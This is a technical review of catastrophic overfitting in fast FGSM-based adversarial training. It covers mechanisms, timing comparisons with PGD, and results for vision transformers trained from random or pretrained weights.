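# Catastrophic overfitting in one-step adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained vision transformers

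## Background: adversarial training, one-step attacks and fine-tuning

Adversarial training is a way to make image classifiers resistant to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough for a neural network to misclassify. During training, an algorithm attacks each image and the network trains on the attacked version. Most of the computation goes into the attacks, so using a one-step attack greatly reduces it. However, a network trained this way from random weights can abruptly lose its resistance to stronger attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better than Free*.

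Many practitioners start with a network, often a vision transformer, that someone else has trained on a large dataset, and continue training it on a smaller one. Few researchers have tested whether one-step adversarial training also collapses in this setting, and their results partly conflict.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks have this weakness because they behave almost linearly. In a linear classifier with weight vector w, adding a perturbation η to the image shifts the output by w·η. If no input value may change by more than ε, the largest shift comes from raising each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. With n input values and an average weight magnitude of m, the output then moves by εmn. This shift grows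 with n even though ε stays fixed, so in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, many invisible changes can add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its contributions cancel on average. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Work on photographs usually gives it in units of 1/255 because pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most 8. The usual budgets are 4 and 8. A perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any single colour value.

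### Training on attacked images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches within the budget for the perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. If the loss is small for every allowed perturbation of an image, no attack within the budget can succeed on it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of useful size, so training methods approximate it, and they differ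 mainly in how much computation they use to do so.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the least. It replaces the loss around x with a linear approximation, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x). The perturbation that maximizes the linear expression within the budget is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every input value moves by the full ε, and the gradient determines only the direction. For logistic regression, this is exactly the worst possible perturbation. For a deep network, it is only as good as the linear approximation of the loss, which tends to get worse as ε grows.

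Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π clips any value outside the budget back to its edge. PGD-k means PGD with k steps. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7 at ε = 8, using a step size of 2 and a random start. Seven steps of 2 can move a value up to 14 units, enough to reach the edge of the budget and then move back inside it.

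To test how well PGD solves the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of ten images, five from each of two datasets. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This led the researchers to conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

Danskin's theorem justifies training on attacked images even though the attack depends on the weights being trained. When the attack exactly solves the inner maximization problem, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Real networks violate the theorem's smoothness conditions and PGD finds only approximate maximizers, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. The theorem gives no reason to expect good results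 from a poor maximizer, which a one-step attack at a large budget can produce.

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the figure means little unless the attack is named. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 87.3%; its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier cut a network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9% by mixing such images into its training, but they tested with the same attack they had trained on, so the result doesn't show how the network would have performed against a multi-step attack. Later work often also tests with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks.

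### Vision transformers

Vision transformers adapt a design from language processing. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches and process them as a language model processes words. A 224 × 224 image in patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives a sequence of 196. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a learned position embedding to mark where the patch came from. One extra learned vector, the class token, joins the sequence. In each layer, an attention step adds to every vector a weighted mixture of information from the whole sequence, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A small two-layer network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the classification head turns the class token's vector into one score per class. The Base version (ViT-B) has 12 layers, vectors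 of 768 numbers and 86 million parameters.

Attention over the whole sequence takes a lot of computation for large images, because the amount grows with the square of the number of patches. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin et al., 2021) restricts attention to windows of 7 × 7 patches, so computation grows only linearly with the number of patches. Its first stage uses finer patches of 4 × 4 pixels, 3,136 of them for a 224 × 224 image, and each patch attends only to the 49 in its window. Alternate layers shift the windows by half a window so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, the network merges neighbouring patches in groups of four, so deeper layers work on a coarser grid. The Base version, Swin-B, is close to ViT-B in size and computation.

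### Fine-tuning and the weights it starts from

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained network on a new task. The network's old head has outputs for the pretraining classes, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace it with a new linear layer that has one output per new class. Adversarial fine-tuning trains on attacked images from the new task, using the min-max objective above with θ initialized to the pretrained values.

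One can choose which parameters to update. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Linear probing updates only the new head and freezes the rest, so the network's internal features stay exactly as pretraining left them. Between these extremes lie methods that change a small part of the network or add a small part to it:

- Bias-only fine-tuning, or BitFit, updates the head and the bias terms, the constants b in each layer's Wx + b. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, introduced it for language models, where biases make up less than 0.1% of the parameters. On a standard set of language tasks it matched full fine-tuning of a base-size model, with an average score of 82.4 against 82.3, while updating a random selection of equally many parameters reached only 78.5. Those tests involved no attacks.
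- Adapters are small trainable modules that one inserts between the frozen layers. In a comparison that Ben-Zaken and colleagues report, they came to 3.6% of the parameters.

The starting weights matter as much as the choice of parameters. Ordinary pretrained weights come from training on unmodified images and carry little resistance to attack. For example, an ordinarily trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM at a large budget. Robustly pretrained weights come from adversarial training on a large dataset, which takes a great deal of compute but has to be done only once. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) notes that robust convolutional networks are available for download and that fine-tuning them takes about as much compute as fine-tuning ordinary ones. Adversarial fine-tuning also takes the same compute from either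 starting point, since the values of the weights do not change the number of operations.

In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) downloaded robust ViT-B and Swin-B weights, adversarially trained at ε = 4 on ImageNet-1K (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes). They fine-tuned them on smaller datasets with both FGSM and PGD-7. Their timings are the best available check on how much time the attack takes.

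### Counting the passes

A pass here means one forward computation from image to loss and one backward computation of gradients. Each PGD step takes one pass to compute a new gradient with respect to the pixels. After the attack, training takes one more pass on the attacked image to compute the gradient with respect to the weights. Each weight update therefore takes eight passes with PGD-7 (seven for the attack and one for the update) and two with FGSM (one for each), so PGD-7 should need four times as much computation.

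Wong and colleagues count the same way when they equate one epoch of FGSM training with two epochs of ordinary training. Some papers count only the attack. *Make Some Noise* (2022) says a PGD-10 attack takes ten times as much computation as its one-step attack. Including the update pass makes the ratio 11 to 2, or 5.5. *Blacksmith* (2023), on adversarial training of vision transformers, says training time grows linearly with the number of PGD steps, which is true under either count. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues measured 104.9 seconds per epoch with PGD-7 and 25.4 with FGSM, a ratio of 4.1.

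Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned Swin-B for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, using one NVIDIA A100 processor. The first two columns of numbers below are their measurements in minutes, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

| Parameters trained | PGD-7 | FGSM | Ratio | Per attack step | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (full fine-tuning) | 810.3 | 231.4 | 3.5 | 96.5 | 134.9 |
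| Biases and head (BitFit) | 779.0 | 199.6 | 3.9 | 96.6 | 103.0 |
| Adapters and head | 796.4 | 198.3 | 4.0 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| Head only (linear probing) | 718.9 | 139.8 | 5.1 | 96.5 | 43.3 |

The ratio averages 4.0 over the four rows, as predicted. Individual ratios fall above and below 4.0 because the prediction counts passes and assumes that each takes the same time. If one attack step adds a minutes over the whole run and all the updates together take u minutes, PGD-7 takes 7a + u and FGSM takes a + u, so the measured times differ by 6a. For full fine-tuning the difference is 578.9 minutes, which gives a = 96.5 and u = 134.9. For linear probing, a is the same but u is only 43.3.

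Zhao and Bagchi also timed fine-tuning without an attack, which consists of updates alone, and the results support this split. Full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours (136 minutes) and linear probing took 0.71 hours (43 minutes), both within about a minute of the values of u that the attacked runs imply. ViT-B shows the same pattern, with ratios of 3.5 for full fine-tuning and 5.0 for linear probing.

u differs between methods because their updates require different amounts of computation. Full fine-tuning computes gradients for every weight matrix on top of the forward and backward computation, so its update takes about 1.4 times as much compute as an attack step. In linear probing, the backward computation can stop at the head, so the update takes less than half as much compute as an attack step. BitFit falls in between, presumably because it skips the large matrices but its backward computation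 must still reach the biases of the earliest layers.

Freezing layers does not shorten the attack, which uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and so must backpropagate through every layer. Going from full fine-tuning to linear probing saves about 91 minutes with either attack, which is 40% of the FGSM time but only 11% of the PGD-7 time. The seven PGD-7 attack steps take about 675 minutes, so full fine-tuning would be only a sixth shorter even if the parameter updates took no time. Compared with fine-tuning on unmodified images, PGD-7 multiplies the time by 6.0 for full fine-tuning and by 16.9 for linear probing, while FGSM multiplies it by 1.7 and 3.3. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM removes six attack steps, which saves at least 579 minutes in this run whichever parameters are trained.

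## How one-step training collapses

Catastrophic overfitting, or collapse for short, is a sudden loss of accuracy against multi-step attacks while accuracy against the one-step training attack stays high or rises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a typical case in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from random weights, using FGSM at ε = 8. Around epoch 23, its test accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded 1.05 times the average FGSM loss, so the single step had been finding perturbations almost as harmful as PGD's.

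On CIFAR-10, the collapse looks like an improvement if one measures only natural and FGSM accuracy. When Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM at ε = 8, the collapsed network ended with 85.2% natural accuracy and 0% accuracy against PGD. Stopping the same training before the collapse gave 71.1% natural accuracy and 38.9% against PGD.

The loss of robustness isn't always permanent. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained for 200 epochs at ε = 8 with RS-FGSM, which starts FGSM from a random point inside the perturbation budget. Accuracy against PGD-7 collapsed at epoch 22, recovered at about epoch 45, and collapsed permanently after about epoch 71.

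The multi-step attack also has to be strong enough to expose the failure. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge et al., 2022) describes collapsed networks, trained on a modified 100-class subset of ImageNet, that AutoAttack could fool but PGD could not.

### Other failures that resemble collapse

In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones. A collapsed network fails against attacks it wasn't trained on, even on its training images. Wong and colleagues measured their 0% accuracy on training data.

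Robust overfitting is a slow decline in robust accuracy on test images as adversarial training continues. It also affects multi-step training, and Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to it in 2020. When Kim and colleagues trained with PGD-2, accuracy against PGD-7 reached nearly 100% on training images, but accuracy against PGD-50 was only 36.0% on test images, even though the network had not collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion distinguished this decline from catastrophic overfitting by training for up to 200 epochs with FGSM plus GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear. Training beyond 30 epochs slightly reduced test robustness, but the network never collapsed.

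Drift from pretrained features can happen only in fine-tuning. As the weights move away from their pretrained values, the network can lose useful features, including any robustness it inherited. This can happen when training with PGD or with no attack at all. If a fine-tuned network loses robustness through drift alone, its accuracies against FGSM and PGD should fall together, because FGSM still approximates the worst perturbation well. In a collapse, accuracy against PGD falls while accuracy against FGSM stays high.

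| Failure | What falls | What stays high | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy on training images | Gradual |
| Robust overfitting | PGD accuracy on test images | PGD accuracy on training images | Gradual |
| Drift from pretrained features | Accuracy that depended on those features | Often, accuracy on the new training images | Gradual |
| Catastrophic overfitting | PGD accuracy on training and test images | FGSM accuracy on both | An epoch or two |

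### How a single step fails

FGSM assumes that the loss is linear inside the budget. When this is exactly true, the full step raises the loss by ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and any smaller step in the same direction raises it less. Training then lowers the loss at the step's endpoint, but the training objective doesn't include the loss at points between the image and that endpoint.

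A small example shows what can go wrong there. Take one image and move it along the FGSM direction. Let t be the distance in units of ε, and let s(t) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the network classifies the image correctly when s is positive. Suppose that

$$s(t) = 1 - 5t + 4.5t^2$$

At t = 0, the score is 1 and the classification is correct. The slope there is −5, so the linear approximation predicts a score of −4 at the full step. The actual score is s(1) = 0.5, so FGSM fails. Half a step gives s(0.5) = −0.375, so the smaller perturbation causes a misclassification. The score is negative for every t between about 0.26 and 0.85, which at ε = 8 means changes of roughly 2.1 to 6.8 units.

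PGD finds this interval easily. With a step of 2 units, t moves by 0.25 at a time, to 0.25, 0.5 and then 0.75. The slope at 0.75 is positive, so the next step goes back to 0.5, and the attack alternates between these two points, both of which the network misclassifies.

Compare this with s(t) = 1 − 0.5t, which is also 0.5 at the full step but stays positive all the way. Both curves give exactly the same loss on the FGSM example, so the training loss can't tell them apart. The same holds for every curve of the form

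$$s(t) = 1 - at + (a - 0.5)t^2$$

With a = 0.5 this is the straight line, and with a = 5 it is the curve above. The curve bends more as a grows from 0.5, but the score doesn't reach zero inside the budget until a = 2 + √2, or about 3.41. Curvature can therefore build up with no visible effect on accuracy until a small further increase lets a multi-step attack succeed. This may partly explain why collapse looks so sudden, though a one-dimensional example cannot explain why a real network's loss would become curved in the first place.

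Real collapsed networks have the gap described in the example. Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed network and found that its perturbations tended to lie between zero and the edge of the budget, whereas on a robust network they lay near the edge. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same pattern for *Frank-Wolfe* attacks, which take several steps without needing a projection. With FGSM training at ε = 8, robustness peaked at epoch 15 and collapse began near epoch 23. The perturbations that the attack found on 1,000 validation images then shrank until most were small.

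The steepness of the loss also affects collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that when RS-FGSM was used to train on separate subsets of CIFAR-10 with increasing step sizes, training on images with large input gradients collapsed first. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes collapse as an imbalance between the inner and outer optimization. This fits the example, where training lowers the loss at the attacked point while the attack gets worse at finding the maximum.

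### The budgets at which convolutional networks collapse

The table gives results for convolutional networks trained from random weights. The 200-epoch runs come from Kim and colleagues, the ImageNet results for RS-FGSM at ε = 2 and 4 come from Wong and colleagues, and the rest come from Andriushchenko and Flammarion. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

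| Data | Training attack | Epochs | Budgets without collapse | Budgets with collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 30 | Up to 6 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | RS-FGSM | 30 | Up to 9 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | RS-FGSM | 200 | Not tested | 8 |
| SVHN | FGSM and RS-FGSM | 15 | Up to 4 | Above 4, depending on the attack |
| Tiny ImageNet | RS-FGSM | 200 | Not tested | 8 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 15 | 2, 4 and 6 | None found |
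| ImageNet | RS-FGSM | 15 | 2 and 4 | 6 |

For RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, training collapses in one row but not in another. The longer runs also used a different learning-rate schedule, so the number of epochs may not be the only cause. A threshold such as "FGSM works up to 6" applies to a particular training setup and may not hold for another.

On ImageNet at ε = 6, RS-FGSM collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM, normally the less stable method, did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated their CIFAR-10 runs with several random seeds but lacked the resources to do so on ImageNet, so this difference could be due to chance.

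Both large and simple networks can collapse. The same researchers saw collapse at ε = 10 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. Training with PGD-2, a two-step attack, also collapsed, though only at larger budgets than training with FGSM.

### Curvature of the loss surface

Wong and colleagues first suggested that FGSM fails because its perturbations are too uniform. Starting from zero, FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly ε up or down, so the network never trains on anything in between and might become robust only at these corners of the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD-10 training and pushing each finished perturbation out to a corner. At ε = 8, this gave 50.6% accuracy against PGD, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0% for FGSM. Corner perturbations are therefore harmless when several gradient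 steps choose the corner.

Their own explanation is that the loss stops being locally linear. They measured this by *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is uniform noise within the budget. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In the ResNet-18 that collapsed around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time. On ImageNet at ε = 2 and 4, alignment declined gradually and no collapse followed, so collapse is associated with a sharp drop rather than with any decline.

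The four-filter network shows how a few weights can do this. After the network collapsed, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Its output on an unmodified image was mostly negative, so the ReLU units after it, which pass on only positive values, were mostly off. Slight random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient almost completely. The filter kept its direction for the rest of training but grew much larger than the others. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set it to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

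They also proved that a wide enough single-layer network with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, and they measured 0.85 in a newly initialized ResNet-18. The loss therefore starts out nearly linear, which explains why FGSM works early in training. The proof covers only random weights, so a network that starts from pretrained weights has no such guarantee.

*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) reports that in deeper networks, earlier layers become distorted sooner and more severely than later ones during collapse.

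To measure what they call decision boundary distortion, Kim and colleagues took the images that a network classifies correctly both before and after the full FGSM step, and counted the share that some smaller step in the same direction would fool. They checked 100 points per image along the straight line from the original to its FGSM example. The curve in the worked example would count as distorted. In their 200-epoch run, distortion appeared when robust accuracy collapsed at epoch 22, disappeared when accuracy recovered, and returned with the final collapse. Training with PGD-2 never produced distortion. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also shows an FGSM-trained network that is fooled by a range of smaller steps but not by the full step.

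Kim and colleagues then checked a few points along the line for each image and trained on the nearest one that the network misclassified. With three points per image, this method reached 33.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images against PGD-50, compared with 0.1% for RS-FGSM and 36.0% for PGD-2 training.

Their method also shrinks the average perturbation, especially early in training, so smaller perturbations alone might have explained the result. To rule this out, they trained a network with RS-FGSM, giving every image their method's average perturbation size for that epoch. That network still collapsed, so the improvement came from choosing the size for each image.

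Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, counted a more extreme symptom, which they call abnormal adversarial examples. These are examples where the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. The worked example is distorted but not abnormal, because its score still falls from 1 to 0.5 over the full step. If the coefficient of t² were 5.5 instead of 4.5, the score would rise to 1.5 and the example would be abnormal, though half a step would still fool the network.

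In RS-FGSM training at ε = 16, Lin and colleagues found a few abnormal examples before the collapse. The number of these examples grew 19-fold at epoch 9, when the collapse began, and an epoch later it was about 66 times the pre-collapse level. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 weight updates.

One proposed explanation is that training on abnormal examples makes the loss more curved, which produces more abnormal examples. Leaving these examples out of training delayed collapse but did not prevent it. So abnormal examples speed up the process, but something else must start it.

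### Features in the data

None of these measurements explains what makes the network bend its loss. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data and tested their idea by changing the data. To each CIFAR-10 image x with label y they added a pattern v(y) that depends only on the class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

The patterns are low-frequency shapes in which every value is +1 or −1, so a pattern changes each pixel value by β units. A network can learn them very easily. They also help against an attacker whose budget is too far below β to cancel them, but not against one whose budget is well above β.

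They then trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at several budgets ε. Training on the original images did not collapse at ε = 4 or ε = 6. When the strength β of the added patterns was much smaller than ε, the network did not use them and robustness stayed about the same. When β was much larger than ε, the network could classify images from the patterns alone and was very robust. When β was close to ε, training collapsed and accuracy against PGD fell to zero. They got similar results with a larger network and on other datasets, including CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

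One experiment tested which features each network used by comparing its performance on images with the right patterns, no patterns, or patterns from the wrong classes. At β = 8 and ε = 6, a network trained with PGD used both the patterns and the original image content, while a network trained without attacks used only the patterns. The FGSM network at first behaved like the PGD network, but after its collapse at epoch 8 it behaved like the network trained without attacks.

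The curvature of the loss followed a similar course. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured it as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the image, averaged over 100 training images. Curvature rose steeply in both FGSM and PGD training before epoch 8, then levelled off under PGD but kept rising under FGSM to about 100 times the PGD value.

From this they infer a chain of events. To be robust, the network has to combine the easy patterns with harder features of the image, which requires a more non-linear function. The added curvature makes FGSM ineffective. Once the attack no longer disrupts the easy patterns, the network no longer needs the harder features and drops them.

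A control experiment supports the first step in the chain. Before adding the patterns, the researchers removed everything in each image that overlapped with them, so that a simple linear rule on the patterns was already robust when the patterns were strong enough. Curvature stayed low in both kinds of training, and no combination of β and ε they tried led to collapse.

This is the best causal evidence available, because the experimenters changed one thing and collapse appeared or disappeared with it. The evidence is weaker for natural images. Curvature follows the same course on unmodified CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, and removing high-frequency detail from the images prevented collapse there, giving 47.0% accuracy against PGD compared with 0% without the filtering. The same filtering had no effect at ε = 16, so high-frequency detail is only some of what makes natural images harmful in this way.

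### Label information in the perturbation

He, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that collapse is *self-fitting*, in which the network learns to recognize the part of an adversarial example that comes from the network itself. They call this part *self-information* and the part that comes from the image *data-information*. The gradient used to compute the perturbation depends on the correct label as well as on the image and the weights, so the perturbation's pattern of plus and minus signs can carry information about the label, and a network can learn to predict the label from it. The researchers observed that the convolutional channels that responded to self-information became dominant while those that responded to the image weakened.

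This explains why collapsed networks often do better on attacked images than on unmodified ones, which curvature alone does not explain. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Kim and colleagues, the RS-FGSM network had 95.1% accuracy against FGSM and 84.5% on unmodified images. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 49.0% and 26.2%. If the perturbation had merely stopped working, accuracy should be about the same on both kinds of image.

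He and colleagues also claim that a collapsed network can recognize only images with enough self-information. The evidence is mixed. On Tiny ImageNet, natural accuracy after collapse was far below the 46.3% that PGD-2 training reached, but on CIFAR-10 collapsed networks still classify more than 80% of unmodified images correctly.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants by adding a small trigger to some training images. The network works normally without the trigger and gives the attacker's chosen answer with it. Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsed network similarly has two pathways, one for the image and one for a trigger-like pattern in the FGSM perturbation, and that the image pathway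 survives.

Their tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16. In a stable network at epoch 5, the FGSM sign patterns of different classes were clearly distinct. In the collapsed network at epoch 20, the distributions of these patterns overlapped completely. They take this to mean that a pathway unrelated to the image was now producing the gradient.

They next looked for a trigger common to all images of a class by penalizing the component of the perturbation that those images share. With this penalty, RS-FGSM training did not collapse, and its final accuracy against PGD-50 was 21.0% instead of 0%. They also found that collapsed networks contain weights far from their layer's average, similar to the one overgrown filter in the four-filter network. Penalizing these outliers also prevented collapse.

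The two tests seem hard to reconcile. If the sign patterns of the classes overlap completely, they can contain little class information. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is weak and makes up only a small part of the perturbation. A direct test would extract the supposed trigger, add it to new images and check whether the network's predictions change. Showing that a penalty prevents collapse is weaker evidence for the trigger, since the penalty may work in some other way.

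Ordinary training can undo collapse, at least for a while. Zhao and colleagues took collapsed networks, trained them for one epoch on unmodified images and then resumed one-step training. They write that collapse tends to return, but it returned in only 7 of their 30 runs. Five of those seven came from the variant that retrained only the first few layers. None of the six runs that retrained all the weights collapsed again.

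### Where the explanations agree and where they differ

Low gradient alignment, boundary distortion and abnormal examples are compatible, because all three describe a loss that is nonlinear within the perturbation budget. Gradient alignment compares gradient directions around the image, boundary distortion is measured along the line from the image to its FGSM example, and abnormal examples are identified from only the two ends of that line. The feature account is also compatible with them, since it offers a reason for the nonlinearity.

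A method's success at preventing collapse does little to show which explanation of collapse is right. Penalties on misaligned gradients, abnormal examples, shared class patterns and outlying weights have all worked in their inventors' experiments, and so has checking intermediate points. Each remedy may be interrupting the same causal process at a different stage.

Researchers disagree about what the perturbations contain after collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that they became high-frequency noise that no longer pointed along the class patterns, even though the network relied on those patterns, and called them meaningless. In contrast, He and colleagues reject that description and argue that the perturbations help the network recognize the image. The high accuracy on FGSM images supports their view. Both findings can be true if the perturbations look like noise relative to the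 image but have a form that this particular network has learned to use.

If interactions between features start the collapse, the perturbation budget at which it happens should change with the dataset, even for the same network and attack. Fine-tuning usually moves a network to a new dataset, so a threshold measured on CIFAR-10 would then be a poor guide to the threshold on the new data. The self-information and backdoor accounts instead place the cause in the perturbation and the weights, so they don't clearly explain why removing the overlap between two sets of image features should prevent collapse, as it did for Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues.

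For FGSM, *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) confirms the pattern Kim and colleagues found, in which collapse creates a new decision boundary along the attack direction and makes small perturbations more effective. Collapse under a second one-step attack produced a completely different boundary, so boundary distortion cannot be the general definition of collapse.

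If collapse begins in the early layers, or needs channels that can specialize in detecting the perturbation, then freezing those parts of a network should make collapse less likely. The curvature explanation gives weaker support for this prediction, because a trainable head can still change the loss's curvature, though in far fewer ways. These are inferences from convolutional networks in which every weight was trainable.

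## Vision transformers trained with one-step attacks from random weights

Nearly everything known about when and why one-step training collapses comes from convolutional networks. Judging how pretraining affects a vision transformer requires comparing it with one trained from random weights. Only a few groups have trained vision transformers from random weights with one-step attacks, mostly on ImageNet at ε = 2 or ε = 4.

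### Nineteen transformers on ImageNet

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, ran the broadest test. They trained 19 models with RS-FGSM at ε = 2 and measured their accuracy against PGD-100. The models came from five families: ViT; Swin; CaiT, a design for deeper transformers; LeViT, which combines attention with convolutional layers; and CrossFormer, which applies attention at several scales. Training lasted 300 epochs, with a learning rate that rose for 20 epochs and then decayed along a cosine curve. This follows the usual schedule for training Swin, or DeiT (a version of ViT that needs no data beyond ImageNet), from random weights.

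For nine of the models, Wu and colleagues also give results at ε = 4. The table shows accuracies in percent.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Natural, ε = 2 | PGD-100, ε = 2 | Natural, ε = 4 | PGD-100, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS24 | 12.0 | 72.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 32.1 |
| CaiT-XXS36 | 17.3 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 73.5 | 34.3 |
| CaiT-S36 | 68.2 | 72.5 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 32.8 |
| LeViT-128 | 7.8 | 67.3 | 44.9 | 64.7 | 32.1 |
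| LeViT-256 | 11.0 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 66.2 | 33.6 |
| LeViT-384 | 39.0 | 70.0 | 46.1 | 65.4 | 31.0 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 64.0 | 31.2 |
| ViT-Small | 22 | 71.4 | 49.4 | 66.9 | 33.8 |
| ViT-Base | 86 | 70.3 | 50.1 | 65.2 | 33.4 |

None of these networks had collapsed. Wu and colleagues attacked six of them with other gradient-based methods, including two from AutoAttack, and their robust accuracy came within about 0.6 points of that under PGD-100. The transformers did better than convolutional networks. A ResNet-50, slightly larger than ViT-Small, reached 43.3% at ε = 2 and 30.1% at ε = 4. However, the comparison may not be fair. CaiT-XXS36 needs as much computation per image as ResNet-50 but took 38 hours to train, compared with 14 for the ResNet, which suggests that the ResNet trained for fewer epochs.

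### Why the decline with size is not collapse

Wu and colleagues found that larger models did worse in the ViT, CaiT and LeViT families, and described this as catastrophic overfitting. Their main example is CaiT-S36, which has almost six times as many parameters as CaiT-XXS24 but was 1.5 points less robust at ε = 2. Its accuracy began to decline gradually partway through training, while that of CaiT-XXS24 kept rising. Swin-Base, also a large model, trained steadily, which they attribute to its restricted attention.

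This decline looks different from the collapse of convolutional networks, which takes PGD accuracy to about zero. It is gradual, and the largest gap within any family in the table is 2.7 points. Natural accuracy fell along with robust accuracy. At ε = 4, the largest model in each of the three families was worse than the middle one on both measures. When Wu and colleagues plotted the two accuracies of their one-step-trained transformers against each other, the points followed a common trend with no outliers, whereas a collapsed network would be far from that trend.

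The effect of the budget is less clear. If a failing attack caused the decline, the decline should be larger at ε = 4, where FGSM's approximation is worse. This holds for LeViT-384, which was 0.8 points behind LeViT-256 at ε = 2 and 2.6 points behind at ε = 4. But CaiT-S36 overtook CaiT-XXS24 at ε = 4.

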